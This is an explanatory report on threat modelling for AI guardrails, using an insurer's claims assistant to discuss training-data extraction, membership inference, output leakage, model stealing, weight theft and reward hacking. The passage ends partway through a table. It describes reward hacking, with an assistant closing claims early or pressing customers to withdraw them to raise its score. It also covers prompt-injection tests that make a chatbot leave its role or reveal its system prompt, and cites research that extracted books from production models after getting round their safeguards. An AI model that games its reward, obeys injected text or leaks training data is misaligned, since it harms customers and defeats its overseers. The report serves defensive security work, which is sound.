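# Threat modelling for AI guardrails: training-data confidentiality, output leakage, reward hacking and model stealing

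## What a threat model and a guardrail are

Threat modelling, which comes from software security, means working out what in a system is worth protecting, who or what could harm it and how, and then deciding which protections to build. The result is a threat model, a structured account that a team can check and revise as the system changes. In AI systems, many of the protections are called guardrails. These are technical limits on a model's training, access, inputs, outputs or actions, each meant to prevent, detect or contain a particular threat.

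Those limits have to be very different for each of five threats to language models. An outsider may recover parts of a model's training data or find out whose records were in it. The model may reveal sensitive information from its input documents to someone with no right to see them. It may get a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Someone with ordinary access may copy the model by collecting its answers. Someone with greater access may steal the model itself or examine its internals to see how it works.

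### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a working group of 15 practitioners, reduces threat modelling to four questions. Adam Shostack, one of the 15, had refined the wording between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains why he thinks people should stop rephrasing the questions.

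To answer "What are we working on?", a team needs a shared picture of the system, often a diagram of which component sends what data to which other. Packt's *How To Use This Book*, an online copy of the opening of Shostack's textbook, has an older version of the question, "What are you building?" Shostack dropped it because "building" includes all the finished parts that nobody can now change easily. A particular problem with AI products is that people tend to draw "the AI" as one box. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an open guide by security practitioners, divides that box into data, one or more models, prompts, retrieval sources, tools and ordinary infrastructure. A conclusion about the model's security does not automatically hold for the application around it.

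The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately open-ended. People can answer it without knowing specialist checklists, of which STRIDE is the best known. The answer also does not have to involve an attacker, which will matter for reward hacking.

"What are we going to do about it?" has four possible answers: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Shostack illustrates elimination with a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. The company never uses the pictures again but has to guard them forever, so it should stop collecting them. Similarly, anyone about to train a model on data they don't need can leave that data out.

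The Manifesto's last question is "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack himself prefers "a good job". The Manifesto's wording was meant for organisations just starting out, and he grants that it helps them, but he finds it hard to define "good enough" and worries that the phrase draws attention away from the long run. Either version of the question is hard to answer for AI systems. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that security teams can offer only statistical assurance for these systems, because the same input can produce different outputs. The OWASP AI Exchange adds that a test result holds only for the model version, configuration and data behind it, so a new system prompt or a changed threshold can invalidate earlier results.

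### The parts of an answer

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant to handle claims. It takes a general language model, runs it on its own servers, and trains it a little more on thousands of old claim letters. It lets the assistant retrieve customers' files and run tools, such as one that books a payment. It then trains the assistant further to increase an automatic score that rises whenever the case system records a case as resolved. Finally, it sells partner firms access to the assistant through a programming interface.

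The insurer's threat model starts from its **assets**, the things whose confidentiality, integrity or availability it wants to protect. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines these properties for machine learning. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the data, algorithm and model, integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, and availability means that authorised parties can use it. The claim letters, the customers' files and the trained model are obvious assets. The small program that computes the "case resolved" score is a less obvious one, and the insurer should care about its integrity because everything the assistant learns in the last round of training depends on it.

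An **adversary** is the assumed attacker, and a useful description covers its goal, knowledge, access and resources. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and access, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens. Vassilev's presentation of the NIST scheme lists the most important capabilities: control over the training set, the model or its source code, or just the ability to send queries. Kumar and colleagues make a coarser distinction between a *black-box* attacker, who only sends queries and observes the responses, and a *white-box* attacker, who knows the algorithm or can read the source code.

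These distinctions determine which guardrails are worth paying for. A clerk at a partner firm and a rival insurer posing as a partner have the same access, but the rival can afford a million queries. A systems administrator at the insurer does not need to query the model if he can read the file that stores it.

The **attack surface** is the set of points at which an adversary can reach an asset, and there are usually several. The OWASP AI Exchange describes two ways training data can get out. Someone can hack the database during development, or later feed a person's record to the finished model and infer from the details of the output that the record was in the training set. Encrypting the database does not prevent the second attack.

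The risk that remains once the guardrails are in place is called **residual risk**, and somebody has to accept it knowingly. Sometimes it is correct to accept a risk without adding guardrails. The OWASP AI Exchange mentions many cases of teams protecting against threats that effectively didn't matter, for instance by defending training data that wasn't sensitive. Where the data is sensitive, some risk will nearly always remain. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, so most defences are used because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

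### How a model comes to be, and what each stage exposes

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the **weights**. Developers train it on text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

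where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token that actually came next. The loss falls as the model gives the real text a higher probability. Nothing in the formula separates a rule of grammar, which is useful everywhere, from somebody's telephone number, which occurs once. Most of what training puts into the weights is general, but some of it is particular passages (this is memorisation), and an adversary can try to get those back out. The weights themselves are now an asset too. Training a large general-purpose model can cost millions of dollars, and whoever copies the file has the result for nothing.

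**Fine-tuning** is the same procedure on a smaller, specialised set of text, here the claim letters, which contain names, injuries and sums of money. The model has no internal access controls, so in principle any user could extract anything it has learned. Even the fact that a letter was in the set can be sensitive, because it shows that a particular person made a claim. The OWASP AI Exchange rates the risk of someone inferring this from a generative model as typically low to zero. That may well be right for a model trained on much of the internet, but the insurer should check for itself because its fine-tuning set is small and sensitive.

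In the next stage, **reinforcement learning**, the model writes an answer $y$ to an input $x$, a **grader** (a program, another model or a person) gives it a score $R(x,y)$, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The insurer wants to score whether the assistant dealt with the claim properly, $R^*(x,y)$, but it can't compute that automatically, so it uses the "case resolved" flag as $R$. The two scores agree on most cases, but where they differ, training follows $R$. An assistant that closes cases early, or talks customers into withdrawing them, will therefore score very well, even if nobody outside the company has interfered.

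After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and any new information reaches the model through its **context**: the system prompt (its standing instructions), the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results and any stored memory. In the usual retrieval set-up, the insurer collects its documents, splits and indexes them, fetches the fragments that best match a question, and inserts them into the context before the model answers. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that the index rarely enforces the same permissions as the system the documents came from, so a customer may get an answer drawn from a file he has no permission to open. Protecting the training data would not prevent this, because the file was never in it. The model may also follow a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction when the insurer meant it only as data, which is called prompt injection.

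A model becomes an **agent** when its output can trigger actions without a person approving each one. The OWASP AI Exchange treats this as a matter of degree, from a camera that opens a door to systems that plan and act in a loop with no human involved. For the insurer, this means sensitive information can now leave in an email or a payment reference as well as in an on-screen reply.

The insurer opens the last route by selling partners access to its model through an interface. A partner that stores enough questions and answers can train its own model to imitate the insurer's. This is called model extraction, and it doesn't require a stolen password or access to the weights.

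### Where the grouping comes from

Security specialists and AI researchers long kept separate lists of what can go wrong with a model. Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard combined the two in 2019, after more than 200 papers on adversarial failures had appeared in two years. Their taxonomy has 11 *intentional* failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and six *unintentional* failures, in which the system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe result. The table compares the five threats with this taxonomy.

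| Threat | Nearest entry in the 2019 taxonomy | Kind | What it compromises | Does the attacker break access rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on training data | Model inversion; membership inference | Intentional | Confidentiality | No |
| Leakage from context in output | None | – | – | – |
| Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Unintentional | Safety of the system | No attacker |
| Copying a model through its answers | Model stealing | Intentional | Confidentiality | No |
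| Theft of the weights | None of its own; closest is exploiting software dependencies | Intentional | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Yes |

*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, and *model inversion* means recovering private features of that data through careful queries. In the taxonomy, "model stealing" means only copying a model by querying it. In the example given there, researchers reproduced a credit-risk model on the BigML service with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes.

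The last column is the most useful part of the taxonomy. Kumar and colleagues found that developers and lawyers repeatedly thought of these failures as traditional attacks involving unauthorized access, such as data exfiltration. In all three query attacks, however, the adversary is an authorized user who sends queries much as any customer would, so a guardrail that only checks whether the user may log in will let all three through.

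The row is empty because the taxonomy dates from a time when the typical target was a classifier, with no customer files in its context to leak. NIST's 2025 list has entries for prompt extraction and for information leaking from user interactions. Sources treat reward hacking less consistently. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites the taxonomy and also counts reward hacking among unintentional failures. However, the threat matrix that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020 covered security failures, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), and NIST leaves non-adversarial flaws out of its scope.

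### Two senses of "guardrail"

Many writers use "guardrail" narrowly, to mean a filter added to a model. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) formally defines it as a system $G$, separate from the model $M$, that filters or modifies the model's output for a prompt $x$ before the user sees it, so that the user receives $y' = G(M(y \mid x))$. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI and AI safety, likewise treats programmable guardrails as a type of content-safety filter. Such filters are attractive for practical reasons. According to IAPP's *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, a team can add them to a finished model without retraining it, update them independently and use one set for many products.

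Other writers define guardrails much more broadly. IBM's *What are AI guardrails?* includes access controls, encryption, monitoring and logging. The OWASP AI Exchange mostly uses the term "controls" and sorts them into four groups: managing, building resilient models, watching, and limiting data and behaviour. Run-time filtering belongs only to the watching group.

This report uses "guardrail" in the wide sense and "filter" for the narrow one, because a filter does not address most of the insurer's problem. A thief who copies the weights never sends a query, and can then run the model without the filter. Reward hacking arises during training and may produce a polite message saying that the case is closed, which a filter for offensive or confidential content would not stop. Membership inference and extraction both work from ordinary answers, so inspecting one answer at a time finds nothing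 to block. Other run-time measures can still help, such as limiting how many queries a partner may send or looking for suspicious series of queries. A filter is best suited to leakage from context, but even there the insurer does better to check permissions before retrieval, so that the wrong file never reaches the model.

Filters also have a limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that could in principle write any text of finite length, a perfect guard (a program that stops all forbidden outputs and lets all the others through) exists exactly when some algorithm can tell whether a given output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm is already a perfect guard, and a perfect guard decides the policy by what it lets through. "Never print an account number from this list" is decidable by comparing strings, though a number spelled out in words would pass.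 "Never write a program that would delete a file" is undecidable, because no algorithm can tell for every program what it will eventually do.

The proof gives no error rates, and the paper states explicitly that the proof does not show guardrails to be ineffective. The filter's location is a more pressing limit for the insurer, because even a perfect filter would not protect a weights file on a badly secured server.

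## Turning a threat into a guardrail

Security specialists have developed several methods for answering the question "What can go wrong?", because it is hard to answer completely. The methods differ mainly in how they sort threats: by type of harm, by the attacker's route to a goal, by techniques attackers have used before, or by the asset at stake. The sorting affects what a team builds, because two threats that need quite different guardrails can fall under the same heading.

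### Types of harm

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. It is a checklist of six harms, and a team considers each of them for every component and data flow in its diagram. For the insurer's assistant, the six might look like this:

- Spoofing: someone poses as a partner firm.
- Tampering: someone alters the old claim letters before the insurer trains on them.
- Repudiation: someone misuses the assistant and can deny it later, because nobody kept a log.
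- Information disclosure: someone reads what he has no right to read.
- Denial of service: someone floods the assistant with requests so that customers can't use it.
- Elevation of privilege: someone gets the assistant to book a payment that he couldn't have booked himself.

STRIDE is quick, and it stops teams from overlooking whole categories (logging is an easy one to forget). But its information disclosure category is too broad for a team to choose a defence from it. It covers recovering training data, getting the assistant to reveal a customer's file, copying the model through its answers and stealing its weights. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) adapts the category to language models and includes both prompting a model for memorised data and reverse engineering it, but suggests different defences for each. Against leaks of memorised data, it suggests cleaning the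 training data, protecting privacy during training and checking outputs. Against reverse engineering of a model on a user's device, it suggests encryption and a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a processor that other software can't read.

Narrowing the category creates a different problem because it can leave threats off the checklist. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) translates information disclosure as model inversion, which concerns only training data. The paper mentions model stealing elsewhere as an attack on the model, but its version of the checklist has no row for it.

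Neither adaptation covers reward hacking. All six definitions that Moia and colleagues use begin with an adversary, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz state that their framework does not yet cover reinforcement learning. A team relying on STRIDE alone would probably never list the assistant closing cases early as a threat.

Researchers at KU Leuven developed LINDDUN, a similar checklist for privacy. Its seven categories are linking data about a person, identifying the person, non-repudiation, detecting that the person is involved, data disclosure, unawareness (people don't know about or can't control the use of their data) and non-compliance. Membership inference is hard to place in STRIDE but fits "detecting" almost exactly, since the attacker learns only that someone's record was in the training data. LINDDUN can also conflict with STRIDE, because it treats non-repudiation as a threat. A full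 log of who asked what protects the insurer from repudiation, but a customer who asked about a claim for psychiatric treatment may not want a permanent record of the question. LINDDUN is not much use for analysing the theft of weights that contain no personal data.

### Routes and known techniques

An attack tree starts from something the adversary wants and works backwards. The team puts the goal at the root, writes the alternative routes underneath, and breaks each route into steps until every step is concrete enough to estimate. Bruce Schneier popularised the technique in 1999. If the adversary has to complete every step $s$ on a route $r$, at a cost $c(s)$, then the cheapest way to the goal costs

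$$C = \min_{r} \sum_{s \in r} c(s).$$

Suppose a rival wants a working copy of the insurer's model. Collecting enough answers and training an imitation on them would cost £200,000, while bribing an administrator to copy the model file would cost £50,000. A query limit that doubles the cost of collecting answers leaves $C$ at £50,000, so the insurer would do better to let fewer people read the file. In practice nobody knows these costs very well, and most of the benefit comes from comparing the alternatives.

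A tree also shows when a theft is a step towards another attack. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of an adversary who steals a model from a development environment, experiments on it in private to find inputs that manipulate it, and then uses those inputs against the deployed system. An insurer with no commercial reason to keep its model secret might still want to protect it to prevent such an attack. But the method only works for goals that somebody thought to put at the root of a tree, and reward hacking has no attacker whose goal could go there.

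Checking a tree against MITRE ATLAS is a good way to catch some of the attack routes the team has overlooked. ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers and researchers have used against AI systems, and MITRE revises it as new attacks come in. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out that it provides no method for carrying out an assessment, and Moia and colleagues consider its coverage of systems built around language models limited. It will also help least with attacks that nobody has tried yet.

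### Assets and attack surfaces

The matrix in the OWASP AI Exchange is probably the most useful arrangement of threats for choosing guardrails. It lists an asset and the kind of damage to it, then the places where an adversary could reach that asset, and then the threat. Three threats fall under model confidentiality, and a non-specialist would describe all of them as model theft.

In one model-stealing threat, the adversary uses the model normally and collects pairs of inputs and outputs. The relevant guardrails are access control, rate limits, monitoring and the detection of suspicious series of inputs. In another, the adversary breaks into the running system and copies the model. Keeping the stored weights confidential helps against this, and confidential computing, which protects the model while the processor is using it, may also help, but rate limits don't. The remaining threat is a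 leak from the engineering environment before the model is deployed. Securing the insurer's production server doesn't protect a copy on an engineer's laptop, so the development environment needs its own guardrails.

The matrix has many more rows than most teams need. The OWASP AI Exchange provides a series of questions about the system to help teams select the relevant rows. The table shows how the insurer might answer the main questions.

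| Question | The insurer's answer | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker's text reach a generative model? | Yes, in messages and documents | Prompt injection, directly or through a document |
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | A supplier trained it; the insurer fine-tunes it | A corrupted model from the supplier; corrupted claim letters; tampering during development |
| Does the system add data to the input? | Yes, customers' files and a system prompt | Manipulation of the files or their index; leaks from the index |
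| Who runs the model? | The insurer | Tampering with the deployed model |
| Can the model trigger actions? | Yes, emails and payments | Greater damage from all of the above; data leaving through an action |
| Is the training data sensitive? | Yes | Disclosure in output; model inversion; membership inference; a leak during development |
| Is the model valuable intellectual property that the insurer trained? | Yes, after fine-tuning | All three kinds of model theft |
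| Is the input sensitive? | Yes | Leaks of the input, for example from logs |
| Does the model produce text? | Yes | Output that carries malicious code into a web page |

A "yes" only means that a threat applies in theory. The team then has to decide whether the harm matters in its case. For example, any agent built on a language model is in theory open to instructions hidden in a document. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, this risk needs no treatment if the only worry is a data leak and the system has no way of sending data to an attacker. The insurer can't use this exemption because its assistant sends emails.

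The questions are very good at shortening the list, but none of them leads to reward hacking, because the OWASP AI Exchange considers unwanted behaviour here only where an attacker causes it. The insurer should also ask what score it trains the assistant on, and how that score could rise while claims handling gets worse.

### When a supplier hosts the model

The answers change if the insurer rents a model from a supplier that runs both the model and its serving infrastructure. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, the insurer still has to secure its own application, prompts, retrieved data, user identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. If the insurer fine-tunes the hosted model, it shares responsibility for the adaptation with the supplier. A product may combine a rented model with others that the insurer runs itself, so it makes more sense to assign responsibility for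 each component than for the whole product.

Protecting the deployed weights from theft would now be mainly the supplier's job. Customers' files would be a bigger worry than before, because they would have to leave the insurer's systems in a form the model can read. The insurer would need to find out where the model runs (a "private instance" sometimes means only a private interface), what the supplier logs, how long it keeps the logs and whether it trains on customers' inputs. If the supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, the insurer can accept the risk, add its own protections or go elsewhere. Hosting the model in-house isn't automatically safer, since a supplier may well protect its servers better than an insurer can.

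### What two recent adaptations achieved

Both adaptations of STRIDE did more than redefine its categories. Moia and colleagues reviewed 198 works, compiled 52 threats and 47 mitigations, and then applied STRIDE to four scenarios: developing a chatbot's model on a company's premises, running a chatbot on a user's device, running an application in the cloud, and running an agent split between a device and the cloud.

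Their results are a good reason to start with a concrete deployment. Reverse engineering is a threat when the model sits on users' devices. The insurer keeps its model on a server, so it can rule out that threat unless somebody steals the weights. Impersonating a user scores 6.4 out of 10 for severity in the cloud application, where an adversary can connect from anywhere, and 5.0 on the device, where the adversary needs physical access or malware.

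The scores are much less reliable. Moia and colleagues rated every threat with two standard methods, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and the OWASP Risk Rating, and the two often disagree. Six threats are "critical" under the OWASP method and none are under CVSS. They can also rank threats in opposite orders. CVSS gives copying a model through its answers 5.3 and reverse engineering it 4.0, while the OWASP method rates copying "low" and reverse engineering "high". A company with money for only one guardrail would choose differently depending on the method it used.

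Some of this is judgement, as Moia and colleagues acknowledge, and their paper also appears to contain mistakes. They write that the score for running up costs on a victim's account rises in the on-device scenario, but their tables show it falling from 6.9 to 4.8. They also did not measure how well combinations of defences work. The scenarios are useful for identifying which threats apply, but a team should rank those threats itself.

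Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their four-step procedure: map the data flows, go through the adapted STRIDE categories at each boundary, draw attack trees, and choose mitigations by risk score. The score is $R = L \times I$, where likelihood $L$ and impact $I$ each run from 1 to 5, and 20 or more counts as critical. They applied the procedure to a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 adversarial prompts in five categories and ran each three times, for 150 interactions. Two reviewers judged the responses, and an attack succeeded if the chatbot left its intended role, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content.

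Attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first. The pair then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around each email so that the model would treat it as data. The success rate fell to 15%, and the risk score for prompt injection fell from 20 to 10.

The experiment compares a chatbot with and without two mitigations, so it does not measure what threat modelling achieves. No second team used a different method, or no method, and such a team might well have chosen the same mitigations, because prompt injection is the best-known threat to language models. The test also did not cover model theft or the extraction of training data. The published figures cannot all be exact, since each category had 30 trials and a reported rate of 85% would mean 25.5 successes. Even if the figures were exact, 150 trials on one model in a sandbox, with no real users, are weak evidence of how the mitigations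 would perform against an adversary who knows about the markers and adapts to them. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz list the single case study and the reliance on analysts' judgement as limitations.

### The threat entry

However a team finds threats, it needs to record them in a form that leads to a decision. A **threat entry** is one row of a threat model, with seven fields. The table shows an entry for a simple threat to the insurer, the theft of a partner's access key. The key is a secret string that the partner's software sends with each request to prove its identity. The numbers in the table are invented.

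| Field | What belongs there | Entry for a stolen access key |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What the team wants to protect, and which property of it | The confidentiality of the customer files that the partner can query |
| Adversary and access | Goal, knowledge, resources and starting access | An outsider who wants customers' data; he has no account, but the key gives him the partner's access |
| Route | The steps from that access to the asset | A developer at the partner publishes program code with the key in it; the outsider finds it and sends requests as the partner |
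| Guardrail and its place | What prevents, detects or contains the attack, and where it sits | At the gateway in front of the model: the key works only from the partner's network, only for the partner's own customers, never for payments, and for at most 2,000 requests a day. It expires after 30 days. Unusual traffic raises an alarm, and staff can revoke the key |
| Test | What a tester does, and which result counts as failure | Every month a tester tries a key from outside the network, for another partner's customer, for a payment, over the limit and after revocation. If any request succeeds, the test fails |
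| Residual risk | What can still happen, and who accepts it | A thief inside the partner's network could get up to 60,000 answers in 30 days if nobody notices. The head of partner services accepts this in writing |
| Event that triggers review | What would make the entry out of date | A new tool, wider file permissions, a change to the gateway, or any leaked key |

Theft of access keys is a mundane threat, but it may be a serious one. Moia and colleagues rate it "medium" under CVSS and "critical" under the OWASP method.

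The OWASP AI Exchange recommends enforcing access control in the infrastructure around the model. If the insurer instead wrote "only discuss this partner's customers" into the system prompt, anyone who manipulated the model could get around the rule. An input filter would also give little protection here, because the thief's requests may look just like the partner's.

Residual risk is the field people are most tempted to leave vague. Writing "60,000 answers" instead of "low" gives a manager a specific figure to reject, and she might ask for a lower limit or a key that expires after a week. The same number might be an acceptable risk to customer files but too great a risk to the model, which someone could try to copy using those answers. Model copying therefore needs a separate entry, especially since a partner that seems honest could also attempt it with its own key.

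Not every threat needs this much work right away. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests starting with the highest risks and with controls that are cheap and quick to put in place.

### Do agents break the method?

So far, a team could write down the route in advance. Agents make this much harder. An agent that has ten tools and takes eight steps can call them in $10^8$ (a hundred million) different sequences, not counting the different inputs it could write into each call. No team can check them all for what could go wrong.

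Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that harm can arise from a combination of actions that were each authorised. It can also be delayed, since a malicious document that an agent reads today may corrupt its stored memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. Chu adds that sorting threats by type of attack doesn't show designers where to put controls. For example, a mathematically crafted input and a document that poisons memory may both be classed as "adversarial inputs", although the first calls for a defence in the model and the second for one in memory management.

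To find gaps in defences, Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of seven architectural layers and four timescales. Seven of the 28 cells contained no defences, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. This suggests where the gaps are, but Chu did all the sorting alone and says any cell count could be off by at least one paper, so a cell that looks empty may contain a defence. The grid also leaves out defences that companies use but haven't published.

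The OWASP AI Exchange acknowledges that nobody can specify all of an agent's workflows at design time. It still considers threat modelling necessary, but says that run-time monitoring, human oversight and limits on privileges have to cover what the team couldn't list. An agent should have no tool access by default and receive only the permissions it needs for the task.

A team can list an agent's capabilities even when it can't list every workflow. Ten tools, for example, make only 45 pairs. The OWASP AI Exchange says that an agent can leak sensitive data to an attacker only if it reads text that the attacker controls, has access to the data, and has a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these conditions blocks every workflow that ends in such a leak, including those that nobody imagined. For instance, the insurer could have the gateway block emails to unknown addresses in any session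 where the assistant has opened a customer's file.

Monitoring is the weaker half of the reply because it depends on somebody recognising the attack, while a limit on privileges works even if nobody does. Chu argues that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack in another. If that is even roughly right, monitoring payments won't reveal a corrupted memory until it leads to a strange payment.

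Privilege limits also have a gap. If the assistant may pay out up to £500 without approval, forty payments of £500 are all within its permissions. The insurer can cap the daily total, but only if it has thought about payments adding up. The evidence is thinnest for these slow, cumulative cases. None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tests attacks that build up across sessions, and the OWASP AI Exchange acknowledges that methods for evaluating agent security are still developing. The list of threats for an agent therefore can't be finished before release. When the logs show a sequence of actions that nobody had anticipated, the team should add it to the list.

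## Attacks on the confidentiality of training data

Fine-tuning may leave some of the contents of the insurer's old claim letters in the assistant's weights. What an adversary can learn about the letters depends on which of four attacks he uses.

### Four attacks

In **training-data extraction**, the adversary gets the model to reproduce text from a training record. He does not need to have seen the record, but knowing how it begins helps. In **membership inference**, he already has a record, or a close guess at it, and tries to find out whether the developer trained on it.

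**Model inversion** recovers characteristics of a person or group from the model's responses, without necessarily reproducing any record. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) used a person's name and a face-recognition model's confidence scores to reconstruct a recognisable face that was not a copy of any training photograph.

**Property inference** reveals a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of claims that concern psychiatric treatment. Ateniese and colleagues (2015) could tell from a speech recogniser's parameters whether it had been trained on speakers of Indian English. The attack exposes no individual, but a rival insurer might pay for such information.

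The query counts in the table are rough figures from OWASP's *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange.

| Attack | What the adversary learns | What he starts with | Typical number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The text of a record | Query access, ideally with the record's opening words | Dozens to hundreds |
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training set | The record, and preferably the probabilities the model gives it | One for a known person, many for a long list of people |
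| Model inversion | Characteristics of a person or group | A name or partial details, and usually confidence scores | Thousands, or roughly a tenth of that with full knowledge of the model |
| Property inference | A fact about the whole training set | Usually the weights, or similar models for comparison | – |

The insurer's limit of 2,000 requests a day might delay model inversion by a few days and would hardly affect the other attacks. OWASP describes rate limits as a way to slow attacks and give the defender time to notice them.

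Inversion and extraction can be hard to tell apart in a language model. If someone types a claimant's name and the assistant continues with the right injury, but in words that don't appear in any of the letters in the training data, either term would fit. Most of the evidence on language models concerns extraction and membership inference.

### Why models memorise

A model can reduce its loss on most text by learning general patterns. No pattern predicts the digits of a policy number, so the model can reduce its loss on them only by storing them. Unusual strings are therefore likely candidates for memorisation, although a model does not store most strings that it sees only once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that the records most exposed to membership inference tended to be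 longer and to contain more unusual words.

Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) saw this in Phi 4, a model that Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. When the researchers tested it on one such book, it reproduced only four short passages, including quotations from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech that also appear all over the internet.

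Memorisation can also increase with the size of both the model and the dataset, according to *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). This is a tendency across many texts, and it can fail for a single one. Cooper and colleagues found that a model with 12 billion weights reproduced slightly more of the novel *Sandman Slim* than a model with 70 billion did.

There is no obviously safe time in training for the insurer to use its most sensitive letters. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorisation in the small model Pythia-1B happened early in training, while Hayes and colleagues found that records used late in training were easier to identify as members. These results concern different attacks, so both can be true. Nobody can yet reliably predict which records a model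 will memorise, so the insurer has to test for memorisation.

### Measuring extraction

A model can memorise a text without ever producing it. The standard test of whether a model will reproduce training text gives it 50 tokens from a known passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. In the simplest version, the model always chooses the most probable next token, so the answer is yes or no. Deployed systems usually pick at random among several probable tokens, so the same prompt can produce the training text on one attempt and something else on the next.

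**Probabilistic extraction** measures how often this happens. If the prompt consists of the first $a$ tokens and the target is the following $k$ tokens, the chance that one attempt reproduces the target exactly is

$$q = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Long targets normally have tiny probabilities. Even if the model gave each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, it would produce the whole passage on only about 0.5% of attempts. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability $q$ is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Someone with the weights can calculate $q$ in a single pass, without generating anything.

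An adversary who can only send queries has to keep trying. The chance that he gets the passage at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.1\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this probability is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A partner using its full allowance of 2,000 requests would have an 86% chance of getting the passage within a day, so the insurer can't treat a one-in-a-thousand leak as negligible.

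At the other extreme, some memorised text has no realistic chance of being output. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, calculate that a passage with $q = 10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to appear with 95% probability. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They propose calling a text "extractably memorised" only if there is good evidence that the model memorised it and some procedure can produce it within a realistic number of queries. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets the first condition, but only 12.3% also comes out verbatim within 100,000 queries.

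A good model can guess a short continuation it has never seen, so testing for memorisation requires a comparison with text from outside the training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model correctly completed the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the old passages and 1.84% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was guessing. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one success among the new passages involved text that was already in the training data.

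This matters for claim letters because many of the secrets in them are short. If the assistant completes "the claimant was hit from behind and suffered" with "whiplash", it has probably just guessed. The insurer can test for memorisation by keeping some comparable letters out of training. If the insurer chooses the training and held-back letters in the same way, and suspects memorisation only when a training letter scores higher than all $N$ held-back letters, the false-positive rate for each letter is at most $1/(N+1)$. With 999 held-back letters, that is 0.1%.

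A letter that passes may still be in the weights in a form that this prompt didn't bring out. The comparison limits false alarms but not the number of secrets it misses.

### From scattered passages to whole books

Carlini and colleagues (2021) showed that extraction works on large language models. They recovered verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, telephone numbers and email addresses. Nasr and colleagues (2023) then extracted training text from ChatGPT, although OpenAI had trained it to act as a chatbot and not simply to continue text. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a collection of text that the company had probably used.

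Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested how much of individual books models had memorised, using 14 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models and 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the *Harry Potter* book, it produced a nearly perfect copy.

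Across random passages from the same collection of books, Llama's extraction rate was about 0.6%. Such an average would be of little use to the insurer, however reassuring, because a claimant cares whether his own letter can be extracted. The insurer needs a result for every letter and should look at the worst results first.

Commercial systems have additional safeguards, which did not always help. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. Their best runs recovered the following shares of the first *Harry Potter* book, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word:

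| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main run | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
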